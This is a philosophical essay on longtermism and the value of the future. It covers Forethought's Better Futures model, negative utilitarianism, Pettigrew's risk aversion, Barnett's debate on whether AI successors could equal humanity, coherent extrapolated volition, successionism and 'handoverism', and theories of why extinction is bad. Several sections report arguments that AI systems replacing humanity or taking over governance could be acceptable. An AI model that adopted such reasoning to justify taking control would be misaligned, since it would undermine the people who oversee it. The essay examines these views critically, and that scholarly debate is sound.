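The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that present actions could have lasting effects but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects would be good. For example, immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes or learn from them, and a space treaty signed now might block a better one that superintelligence could have helped to write. This is a serious problem for detailed plans for the distant future, but less so for measures that keep options open. Forethought suggests temporarily banning claims on resources in space and having major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

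MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his judgement rather than the result of a model.

### Better Futures and its critics

The potential gain from improving the future depends on how good it would be by default. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, estimates the expected value of the future as S × F. S, for "Surviving", is the probability that humanity avoids a near-worthless future this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

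In the main example from Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The gap widens if survival is more likely or the default future is worse:

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best surviving future | Ratio |
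|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of possible futures, which even a utopia by ordinary standards would probably miss. On this view, a future without war or disease could have an F of only 10%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that great futures are therefore very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers built aeroplanes because they were trying to. A future with a tiny share of the best feasible value could also be much better than the world today, and a reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that it need not be barren or joyless.

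The ratios in the table compare complete solutions, which nobody can deliver. In the main example, one percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one point of S. Working on survival is still better if the same effort would raise S by more than eight times as many points as it would raise F. That is plausible for AGI developers, because another year of testing might cut the launch risk by several points, while nobody knows how to measure an improvement in F. Forethought calls this the strongest argument against its view and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

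The model can also justify alarming risks. Doubling F to 20% would make up for halving S to 40%. A leader who believed that winning the AGI race would double F could therefore accept a rise in existential risk from 20% to 60%. Since leaders usually think their own values are better than their rivals', many of them could persuade themselves to take that risk.

Forethought says people should not maximise good outcomes by any means necessary, and that committing to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. It recommends aiming first for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still steer towards a wide range of good futures. That goal makes a reckless race much harder to defend, but agreeing on it would be difficult. One reader of *Against Maxipok* thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end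 the world, but would find it much harder to agree on any decision that locks in values or even a way of making decisions.

### When survival might be bad

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that one of the series' models leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. People might spread suffering wildlife to other planets or give digital minds no moral consideration. If F is negative, reducing existential risk lowers the expected value of the future. With F at −10%, for example, raising S from 80% to 90% lowers it from −8% to −9%.

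Whether F is negative depends partly on how heavily we weigh suffering. MacAskill estimates that it should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. Suppose 95% of future lives are happy and 5% are miserable to the same degree. If suffering counts ten times as much, the average value per life is still positive, at 0.95 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.45. It turns negative only at a weight above 19. If 20% of lives were miserable, it would turn negative at any weight above 4.

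Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. One negative utilitarian wrote in *Discussion Thread*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, that extinction itself is not bad and that people should work on improving lives instead of prolonging humanity's existence.

The philosopher R. N. Smart published the classic objection to negative utilitarianism in *Mind* in 1958. He was responding to Karl Popper, who had proposed that relieving suffering should take priority over promoting happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Firing it would prevent the suffering that some people would certainly experience if humanity survived. Under negative utilitarianism, the ruler should therefore become a "benevolent world-exploder", which Smart thought plainly wicked.

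Some replies are practical. When a participant in the *Discussion Thread* asked why people who expect a bad future do not try to cause extinction, another answered that it would be hard to do without breaking sound rules against lying and killing. Wild animals might also go on suffering for millions of years without humans, and aliens might settle Earth. An AI system that killed everyone could create suffering minds. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to welcome a reckless AGI launch, but they do not answer Smart's objection. His hypothetical weapon is painless and certain to work, and he could stipulate that it kills the animals too.

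A person can also aim to reduce suffering while accepting a constraint against killing, which would forbid the ruler from using the weapon. But this person would still think humanity's end was for the best if everyone freely decided to have no more children and the last generation lived comfortably.

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who defends suffering-focused views, replies that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would require the ruler to kill everyone if happier beings could take their place. Knutsson is right that Smart's objection also applies to ordinary utilitarianism, but it applies in fewer cases. An ordinary utilitarian would destroy humanity only if something better followed or if the future would otherwise be bad on balance. A strict negative utilitarian would do so even if one person had a headache and everyone else were very happy.

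### Pettigrew's risk-averse longtermist

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a similar conclusion by changing the rule for ranking gambles rather than by counting suffering more than happiness. He assumes that a year of the worst misery is as bad as a year of the greatest happiness is good, and that a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one.

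Pettigrew replaces expected value with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets cautious people give more weight to bad outcomes. An outcome's weight is the probability of doing at least that well, raised to a power *k*, minus the probability of doing better, raised to the same power. If *k* is 1, this is ordinary expected value. If *k* is 1.5, a 50% chance of 100 happy years is worth only about 35 certain ones, because 0.5 to the power of 1.5 is about 0.35.

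The table shows how this caution affects Pettigrew's four futures. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life. Both long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if *k* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
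| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew compares a charity that makes extinction less likely by one in 100,000 with another that makes a painless extinction more likely by the same amount. In expectation, the first charity adds about a billion very happy years of life. But for someone with a *k* of 1.5, the miserable future has almost five times as much weight as the happy one, so the extinction charity is better than doing nothing, which is better than preventing extinction.

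Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who are not cautious. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous slope. Five would take the risk of climbing on, three would rather turn back, and the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a decision could seriously harm others, the person making it should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, so anyone choosing for humanity may have to be cautious.

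One reply is that a happy future would also contain art, science and other achievements that are valuable in themselves. Pettigrew estimates that if these made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, someone with a *k* of 1.5 would again favour preventing extinction. Someone slightly more cautious, with a *k* of 1.6, would do so only if these achievements made it more than eight times as valuable. Another reply is that people want humanity to continue. Pettigrew answers that they want it to continue in a good way, and a billion years of misery would frustrate that wish.

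His result holds up well when he changes the probability of extinction or the size of each charity's effect. It depends much more on his assumption that the long happy future is so unlikely. If the happy future stays 100 times as likely as the miserable one but both become more probable, someone with a *k* of 1.5 favours preventing extinction again once the happy future's probability exceeds about one in 10,000. With a *k* of 2, that probability must exceed about one in 100. Many people who want to build AGI think a wonderful long future is far more likely than that, so they can be quite cautious without wanting humanity to end.

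Pettigrew does not recommend funding extinction, and he admits that he does not know what to conclude from his argument. But extinction is a very crude way to prevent a miserable future, because it also prevents a happy one. In his model, the extinction charity cuts the chances of long-term misery and of a long happy future by the same proportion, only about 0.001% of their present levels. A charity that reduced the chance of misery by the same amount by making permanent tyranny less likely would be better for everyone, however risk-averse, because it would not reduce the chance of a happy future. A risk-averse longtermist therefore has more reason to worry about who controls AGI, and what they could lock in, than to hope that AGI causes extinction.

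## What "human value" can mean if AI systems could replace us

People on every side of the AGI debate say that they want to protect human value. So far it has rarely mattered exactly what they mean by this, because human welfare, human ideals and the survival of the species have mostly depended on each other. AGI could end that dependence. AI systems might kill or displace humanity and then build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Whether that would be a total loss, a partial loss or no loss depends on what "maximise human value" means.

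### Four readings

Promoting "human value" could mean maximising the welfare of human beings. An AI civilisation would then count for nothing, however happy its members were, because none of them would be human. If AI systems killed everyone, human welfare would be zero for ever. If they took control but treated people well, human welfare might fall only a little or even rise. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", and on this reading that would be fine as long as the humans were happy.

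On a second reading, human value means realising what humans care about now, or would care about if they had learned more and thought harder. People care about their own welfare, but also about freedom, knowledge, love and fairness, and most want their children to inherit the world. People kept by AI systems like pampered pets would lack several of these things. An AI civilisation with friendship and music would preserve part of what people value, although replacing humans would have gone against the wishes of almost everyone alive at the time.

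Someone might instead want the human species to survive. By this standard, extinction would be a total loss even if the AI systems that replaced us were superb, and a few thousand miserable people who kept having children would count as success. Hardly anyone has this as their only aim, but many people may give it some weight.

Finally, the aim could be the welfare of all beings, human or not. The deaths of eight billion people would still be a terrible harm, but a flourishing AI civilisation that lasted long enough could outweigh it. That civilisation would add no value if the AI systems felt nothing, and it would be worse than an empty universe if they suffered.

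The table compares three outcomes.

| What one wants to maximise | AI systems kill everyone and live happy but alien lives | AI systems kill everyone but keep friendship, art and curiosity | AI systems rule and treat people well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of human beings | Total loss | Total loss | Little loss, or a gain |
| What humans care about | Nearly total loss | Partial loss | Depends how much people value governing themselves |
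| Survival of the species | Total loss | Total loss | No loss |
| Welfare of all beings | Possibly a gain | Possibly a gain | Depends mostly on how the AI systems fare |

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 that many supporters of delaying AGI confuse two of these aims. They present their case as impartial utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of all beings, but he thinks it rests on a preference for the human species.

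He reconstructs the usual case for delaying AGI in two steps. The first, from "Astronomical Waste", is that even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth a long delay. The second is that a delay makes it less likely that AI systems will kill humanity or permanently take away its power. Together, these steps seem to justify a delay even if many people die waiting for better medicine.

Barnett objects that the two steps concern different kinds of catastrophe. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, so nearly all future value would be lost, whereas AI systems that wiped out humanity could still settle them. A utilitarian who gives no weight to species, or to whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, would need to know how good the AI civilisation would be before calling human extinction a catastrophe on the same scale. Barnett says that supporters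 of delay rarely offer evidence that such a civilisation would be worse than ours. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on wanting to preserve humanity as a biological category, although he does not claim that most effective altruists who have thought about the subject reason this way.

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations. Everyone alive today will die, and people who do not exist yet will run the world according to their own values. He finds it far from obvious that AI successors would be much worse than human ones from an impartial point of view.

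He thinks extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but that they also stand to lose if AI is delayed. In his example, a ten-year pause halves a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe, which saves 1% of humanity in expectation, while 8.3% die of causes that he assumes AI-driven medicine could have prevented.

He claims only that people seldom make a sound utilitarian case for delay. He accepts that someone could make one, for example by showing that AI systems will not be conscious or that a takeover would cause immense suffering.

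Even so, Barnett's argument needs more than the claim that an AI civilisation might be about as valuable as ours. If it were worth 90% as much, a takeover would still lose a tenth of the future's value. If the future lasts a billion years, that is equivalent to losing 100 million years, which would justify a very long delay by the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste". Barnett therefore has to show either that an AI civilisation would be at least as good as ours on average, or that nobody can say which would be better. He mostly defends the second claim.

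### Whether AI systems would be conscious

A common reply is that humans are conscious and AI systems may not be. Barnett answers that many effective altruists accept functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. If they are right, future AI systems could well be conscious. He adds that most arguments for AI risk assume AI agents with their own preferences, so denying that AI systems will have preferences also weakens the case for fearing them.

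This reply is convincing only to people who think that any system with complex goals matters morally. Barnett can accept that premise because he leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter can consistently fear a system that pursues its goals ruthlessly and feels nothing.

Even moderate doubt about AI consciousness lowers the expected value of an AI civilisation. If AI systems are 70% likely to be conscious and would otherwise be as valuable as humans, their civilisation has 70% of the expected value of ours. Barnett replies that AI systems might be more conscious than people, or more strongly motivated to promote welfare. To make up for the doubt, conscious AI systems would need to be about 1.4 times as valuable as humans. That is possible, but nobody has given much evidence for it, and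 Barnett criticises the other side for the same lack of evidence.

### What AI systems would care about

Another reply is that even conscious AI systems might fill the universe with things of little worth. One commenter argued that humans care about many things that nobody can fully describe, and that AI systems would not care about them by default.

In an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suggested that this intuition often comes from a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Real systems learn from human writing, and human developers shape their behaviour. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects even unaligned AI systems to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts. He would happily give them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share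 his exact values.

Someone can understand a concept without caring about it, though, as a fraudster understands honesty. Children also share much more with their parents than concepts, and several of Barnett's critics expect the next human generation's values to be far closer to ours than those of any AI system. Barnett replies that an impartial utilitarian should compare how much welfare each civilisation would contain, not how close its values are to ours.

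Greenblatt thinks Barnett's analysis misses the key considerations even for a utilitarian who cares about the long-term future. A related objection is that most of the value in a vast civilisation would come from resources deliberately devoted to creating good lives, rather than from whatever its members happened to consume. The important question is then who would devote resources to that purpose, not how pleasant ordinary life would be for an AI system.

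Barnett points out that very few humans are utilitarians either, so human control does not guarantee that anyone would use the galaxies well. One of his critics conceded that the published arguments for preferring human control on these grounds are fairly weak. Barnett makes a good case that people have been more confident than their evidence allows, but a lack of good arguments for human control is not evidence that AI control would be as good.

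### Whether the uncertainty is symmetric

Barnett thinks we have so little evidence that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one, and that we should therefore suspend judgement. Someone who supports delay because of a 51% chance that it helps would have to keep changing sides as new evidence came in. He would rather rely on the effects on people alive now, which he considers much easier to predict.

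Barnett's practical advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with maximising expected value. If the future is astronomically large, even a slight change in the odds outweighs everything that happens to the present generation. Anyone who follows the advice sets aside the reasoning behind "Astronomical Waste" altogether, and could do so without making any claim about species.

This uncertainty may also favor waiting, because humanity could still choose to hand over control later but could not take it back once lost. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand the world to AI systems.

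Barnett doubts that people would use the extra time well. Making AI systems serve human interests could entrench human prejudices and the dominance of one species, and enforcing a pause could require extensive surveillance and coercion. If humanity became permanently hostile to AI minds, the option to hand over later would be worthless. Still, a humanity that had spent decades studying AI minds seems more likely to choose good successors than competing companies are to produce them by accident.

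AI systems could also fare badly while humans remain in control. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger humanity. Someone who wants to maximise the welfare of all beings has to count both dangers, and so has a reason to be careful about creating such systems at all. This case for delay does not depend on favouring humans.

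### Whether it is species bias

Some commenters accepted that they care more about humans and saw nothing wrong with it. One said he values the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that people have to judge the future by their own values, since they have no others.

Barnett asked whether "human values" means his own values, those of everyone now alive, or those of humanity across all generations. He suggested replacing the phrase with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the category sounds. He also compared concern for the species to a nationalism that puts the nation above its people. But he does not believe in objective moral truths, and he grants that utilitarianism is also arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint. He objects to people who favour the human species describing their view as impartial.

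That complaint is fair, but "speciesist" is the wrong word for many of the people he has in mind. Someone who values friendship, curiosity and fairness might prefer AI systems that had all three to human descendants who had lost them. That person cares about what the future contains, regardless of the DNA of those living in it. Only someone who would still choose the human descendants prefers the species itself.

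Barnett suspects that ordinary people care little about the human species. He imagines two scenarios. In one, everyone now alive enjoys 100 years in utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right. But the first scenario also gives people now alive much longer and better lives, so the choice shows only that people do not put the species above everything else. A better test would give everyone the same happy century in both cases and change only who comes next. Many people who chose the first scenario would presumably then choose human successors.

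### Coherent extrapolated volition

Anyone who wants to bring about what humans care about must explain how to identify it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to define it for a superintelligence that would act on the answer. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

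Yudkowsky proposes that an AI work out what humanity would choose if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people we wish we were. The last condition excludes desires that we reject. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his volition does not include killing Steve.

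The AI would then act on wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly conflict. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could block a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too unpredictable or contradictory, it should stop safely instead of guessing.

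Yudkowsky intended this as a way to ask humanity what it wants. The answer might be a quite different system, no superintelligence at all, or even letting AI systems inherit the world. But AI systems that killed everyone without asking would have ignored the procedure. Under this proposal, the interests of AI minds would matter only as far as people, after reflection, cared about them. If the goal were instead to maximise the welfare of all beings, those interests would count whether or not any human cared.

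The main difficulty is that people's wishes might never converge, and the result may depend on how one extrapolates them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know the answer to a mathematical puzzle. Their ways of life have shaped what they want. Similarly, a person might have different values after ten years in a monastery than after ten years in a physics laboratory. He would know more than he does now in either case, so the choice of what he studies would partly determine which values the extrapolation produces.

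Yudkowsky recognised that the programmers have to supply the first definition of volition, and he did not know whether different starting points would lead to the same result. Letting the process rewrite itself does not remove the programmers' influence, because the original version determines which changes count as improvements. He wrote that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

The proposal is more useful for ruling out terrible futures than for choosing among good ones. Fred may never have heard of paperclips or the solar system, but he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. Even without a complete theory of what they would want after reflection, people can reject a takeover that leaves nothing they could ever value. They would need such a theory to decide how much of the future to give to happy AI systems with strange interests.

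### Welcoming AI successors

Some people want AI systems to replace humanity, or at least would not mind. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". Their critics call the view successionism.

One argument for letting AI systems replace us is that they are our children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children", built in our likeness. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Sutton, when asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

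Robin Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* gives this argument an evolutionary basis. He says that in the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is anything that inherits your features because of you, whether or not it has your DNA. Human evolution has long been mostly cultural, and AI systems are inheriting nearly all the culture they can from us, so he considers them unusually worthy descendants. One reader replied that people seldom value descendants just for being descendants, and instead love particular people and humanity in general. Hanson may be right about the biology, but loving their children doesn't commit parents to loving whatever else carries on their culture.

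Daniel Faggella bases his argument on the value of consciousness, which he describes in Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* as a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it for now, but AI systems might carry it much further. This is the most ambitious form of concern for the welfare of all beings, and it depends entirely on AI systems being conscious and living well. If they felt nothing, replacing humanity with them would end the consciousness he wants to preserve.

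Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want to speed up technological progress. One of their founding texts claims that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process. Even if the physics were right, the result would not necessarily be good. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* who defends a form of successionism agrees that anyone whose formula ranks a uniform cloud of gas as the best possible world should distrust the formula. The commenter's example of succession that does not maximise a single quantity is replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. This would sacrifice a great deal of variety, which the commenter also values.

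Kulveit rejects successionism as false and dangerous. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He adds that nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some handover might one day be good, then treating the most likely takeovers as good too.

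Most of Kulveit's essay argues that successionism spreads because it comforts people who build AI and fear the consequences. One reader objected that Kulveit should have answered his opponents' arguments before explaining their psychology, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The reader is right that a belief can be comforting and still be true, but Kulveit's objections to takeover by force do not depend on this psychological explanation.

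### Handing over control while humans survive

AI systems could also govern a world in which humans survive and do well. In *Against Against Handover* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls this idea "handoverism" and distinguishes it from true successionism, which he considers very bad. He sees the state as a service provider, and thinks people might reasonably let honest, competent AI systems govern if they could serve human interests better. In one version, every citizen would have an AI representative that voted as they would if they were better informed, which resembles extrapolated volition applied to each person separately. Citizens could still overrule their representatives.

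Amodei calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He argues that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if the promise is true. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that AI companies have a workable plan for keeping humans in charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he says that every alternative to handing over control that he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

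Alexander and Amodei both put human interests first, but they disagree about what those interests include. If only welfare matters, it would be hard to refuse a benevolent AI government that made everyone healthier and richer. If people also care about governing themselves, they would lose something important even if that government kept every promise.

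## Whether the badness of extinction reduces to deaths

Alexander and Amodei disagree about a future in which AI systems govern well and nobody has to die. A person who minimises deaths might reply that self-government matters only because losing it tends to get people killed, and that extinction is bad only because it kills everyone. Most objectives in the AGI debate do not reduce to deaths in this way, so people in the debate disagree about more than which policy prevents or postpones the most deaths.

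### The same-deaths test

An objective reduces to avoiding deaths only if it ranks outcomes with the same deaths as equally good, because anyone who prefers one such outcome to another must care about something besides deaths. The objective must also rank an outcome higher if people die later or not at all, since someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would also meet the first condition.

Two outcomes have "the same deaths" if everyone now alive would die on the same date in both. It is better to leave out future people, because including them brings back the problem that each birth adds a death. The dates are needed because, without life extension, all 8.2 billion people now alive will die whatever happens, so the number of deaths would be the same in every outcome.

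### Whether extinction only rearranges deaths

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker comes close to arguing from the number of deaths alone. He writes that extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He argues that only AGI could save anyone from dying, so people should build it even at a substantial risk of extinction if the alternative is to stop AI entirely.

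His claim about deaths is true, but it is true of every killing, since a murderer also only brings forward a death that was coming anyway. Murder is terrible largely because it takes away years of life. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, killing them all now would take away about 330 billion years.

Decker responds that death is like sleep and that, because the dead experience nothing, being dead cannot matter to them. But if dying early doesn't harm people, then AGI doesn't benefit them by letting them die later, and he loses his reason for taking the risk. If AGI is valuable because it adds years worth living, then extinction is bad because it takes such years away. This leads back to Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400, which can justify large risks but also gives people a reason to wait if AGI is becoming safer. Decker grants that some safety work is worthwhile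 even for selfish people, but the main choice he presents doesn't include a temporary delay.

One reader objected that Decker was careless about how much the future counts. If the only people who matter are those alive now, a future civilisation spread across the galaxy counts for little, but bringing everyone's death forward is "a really big deal".

The timing of deaths also matters to the species. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity lasts because its members die at different times. If everyone now alive dies over a century, with births in between, civilisation continues, but if they all die in one week, nobody is left. Decker gives the generations that would then never be born a value of zero, and he thinks there is no fixed group of future people to consult about the risk.

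### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths, but people disagree about whether being extinct would itself be bad.

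Someone with an equivalence view sees nothing bad in the state of being extinct, while someone with a further-loss view sees a harm that may be far greater than all the deaths. Torres holds an equivalence view and thinks extinction poses no special moral problem. On this view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is the worst possible, but only because no other could kill as many people. Torres also describes pro-extinctionist views, on which humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, although most people who hold these views condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction.

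Suppose a disaster kills a growing share of humanity. Nearly everyone would agree that it gets worse with each death. Equivalence theorists think the badness levels off when the last person dies, those who see a further loss in extinction itself think it jumps, and pro-extinctionists think it falls.

If everyone stopped having children, humanity could go extinct without anyone dying early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, without coercion, that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. Suppose also that robots look after the last generation, and everyone now alive lives exactly as long as they would have if people had kept having children. Torres would see nothing bad in this ending. Anyone who thinks it a tragedy, or an improvement, is judging it by something other than deaths.

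Even people who hold equivalence views usually count suffering as well as deaths. The last generation might suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not. Torres notes that people comfort each other by saying "It's not the end of the world", which the last generation could not truthfully say. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, takes this suffering so seriously that he might allow some births so that humanity could die out in stages.

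Someone who holds an equivalence view can also agree with the Greek philosopher Epicurus that death is not bad for the person who dies. A painless, instant extinction that nobody saw coming would then harm no one. Torres points out that people who reject Epicurus's view of death would still think such an extinction very bad.

### The case for reduction

Jan Narveson concluded that nobody has a moral obligation to keep humanity going. He saw creating happy people as morally neutral, and in his version of utilitarianism, every duty exists for the sake of someone whose happiness is at stake. If everyone chose not to have children, he thought, there would be no victims, because those people would get what they want and the children they might have had would never exist to miss anything.

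Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion without utilitarianism. Her 2017 paper *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. One possible objection to extinction is that happy lives would never begin, but people who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle. Another is that civilisation and rational life would disappear, but civilisation is not a person and cannot reject anything either. The other objections she considers are pain, early death and the distress of knowing that the end is near, all of which affect living people. She concludes that if extinction had no unwanted effects on anyone alive, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

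Her argument is about whether causing or allowing extinction would be wrong. Contractualism covers what people owe to each other, so someone could accept her conclusion and still think humanity's end would be a great loss. Similarly, if all the speakers of a language freely stopped teaching it to their children, they would wrong nobody, but many people would still regret its loss.

Narveson makes the stronger claim that nothing bad has happened. His argument assumes that creating happy people is morally neutral, which is hard to reconcile with comparisons between possible lives.

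### The case for a further loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to think the opposite. According to The Psychologist's summary, his reason was that even a tiny fraction of humanity could carry on civilisation for millions of years, but civilisation would end if nobody survived.

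With today's population, a war that kills 99% of people would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone would cause another 82 million. If only deaths mattered, the difference between peace and the first war would be 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. For Parfit to be right that the second difference is greater, humanity's absence must be worse than about eight billion deaths.

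To apply the same-deaths test, suppose two wars each kill 99% of people. The survivors of the first war rebuild, while the survivors of the second live just as long but are infertile. Both wars cause the same deaths, so an equivalence theorist could consider the second war worse only because of the survivors' distress, whereas Parfit would consider it incomparably worse.

Parfit thought utilitarians should agree with him because most of the happiness humanity could ever enjoy lies in the future. He thought people who value science, art and moral progress for their own sake should agree too, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and might achieve far more.

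Henry Sidgwick thought happiness was the only ultimate good and that we should maximise its total. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he saw nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If nobody had children, human happiness would end when the people now alive died. On this argument, the loss grows with the number of happy people who would have lived, and there is no loss if future lives would have been miserable.

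Johann Frick rejects Sidgwick's reason, since he thinks the chance of a happy life gives nobody a reason to create a child. But in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as many people think an animal species or a culture is. He thinks the right response to something valuable in this way is to preserve it rather than make as much of it as possible. Someone who values tigers, for example, wants the species to survive but need not want as many tigers as possible.

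Frick's argument therefore gives people a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on 10¹⁶ future lives. By itself, it does not support Bostrom's claim that a year's delay is worthwhile if it increases safety by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. It also allows that people's freedom not to have children could outweigh the reason to keep humanity going.

Samuel Scheffler imagines a world in which everyone has become infertile but lives out a normal lifespan. He argues that many people would lose interest in much of what they do, because projects such as cancer research depend on future people to benefit from them. This part of his argument is compatible with an equivalence view, since despair is a harm to the living, and nobody would despair if everyone died without warning.

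Scheffler also argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. On this view, people who value singing, friendship and jokes have reason to regret a world without these things, even if nobody is left to miss them. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that the dead would lose something too if humanity went extinct. They would die a "second death" because nobody would be left to remember them, and a count of deaths would not include this loss.

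Someone who sees nothing bad in the childless world has to answer all of these arguments. Denying that possible people count answers Sidgwick but not Frick or Scheffler. A better general defence is that people who recoil from the childless world may be imagining a frightened, lonely last generation, even though the example rules that out.

### What people say when asked

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction. The researchers lowered his 99% death toll to 80%, to make recovery more believable, and asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third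 as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it avoided extinction.

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

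| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential risk supporters (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, but this does not show that most people hold an equivalence view. If only deaths count, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying is four times as great as the difference between 80% and 100% dying. A participant who thought humanity's absence was as bad as four billion extra deaths would therefore still say the first difference was greater. With Parfit's 99% instead of 80%, participants would have to think the absence even worse to change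 their answer, so even fewer people would probably find extinction uniquely bad.

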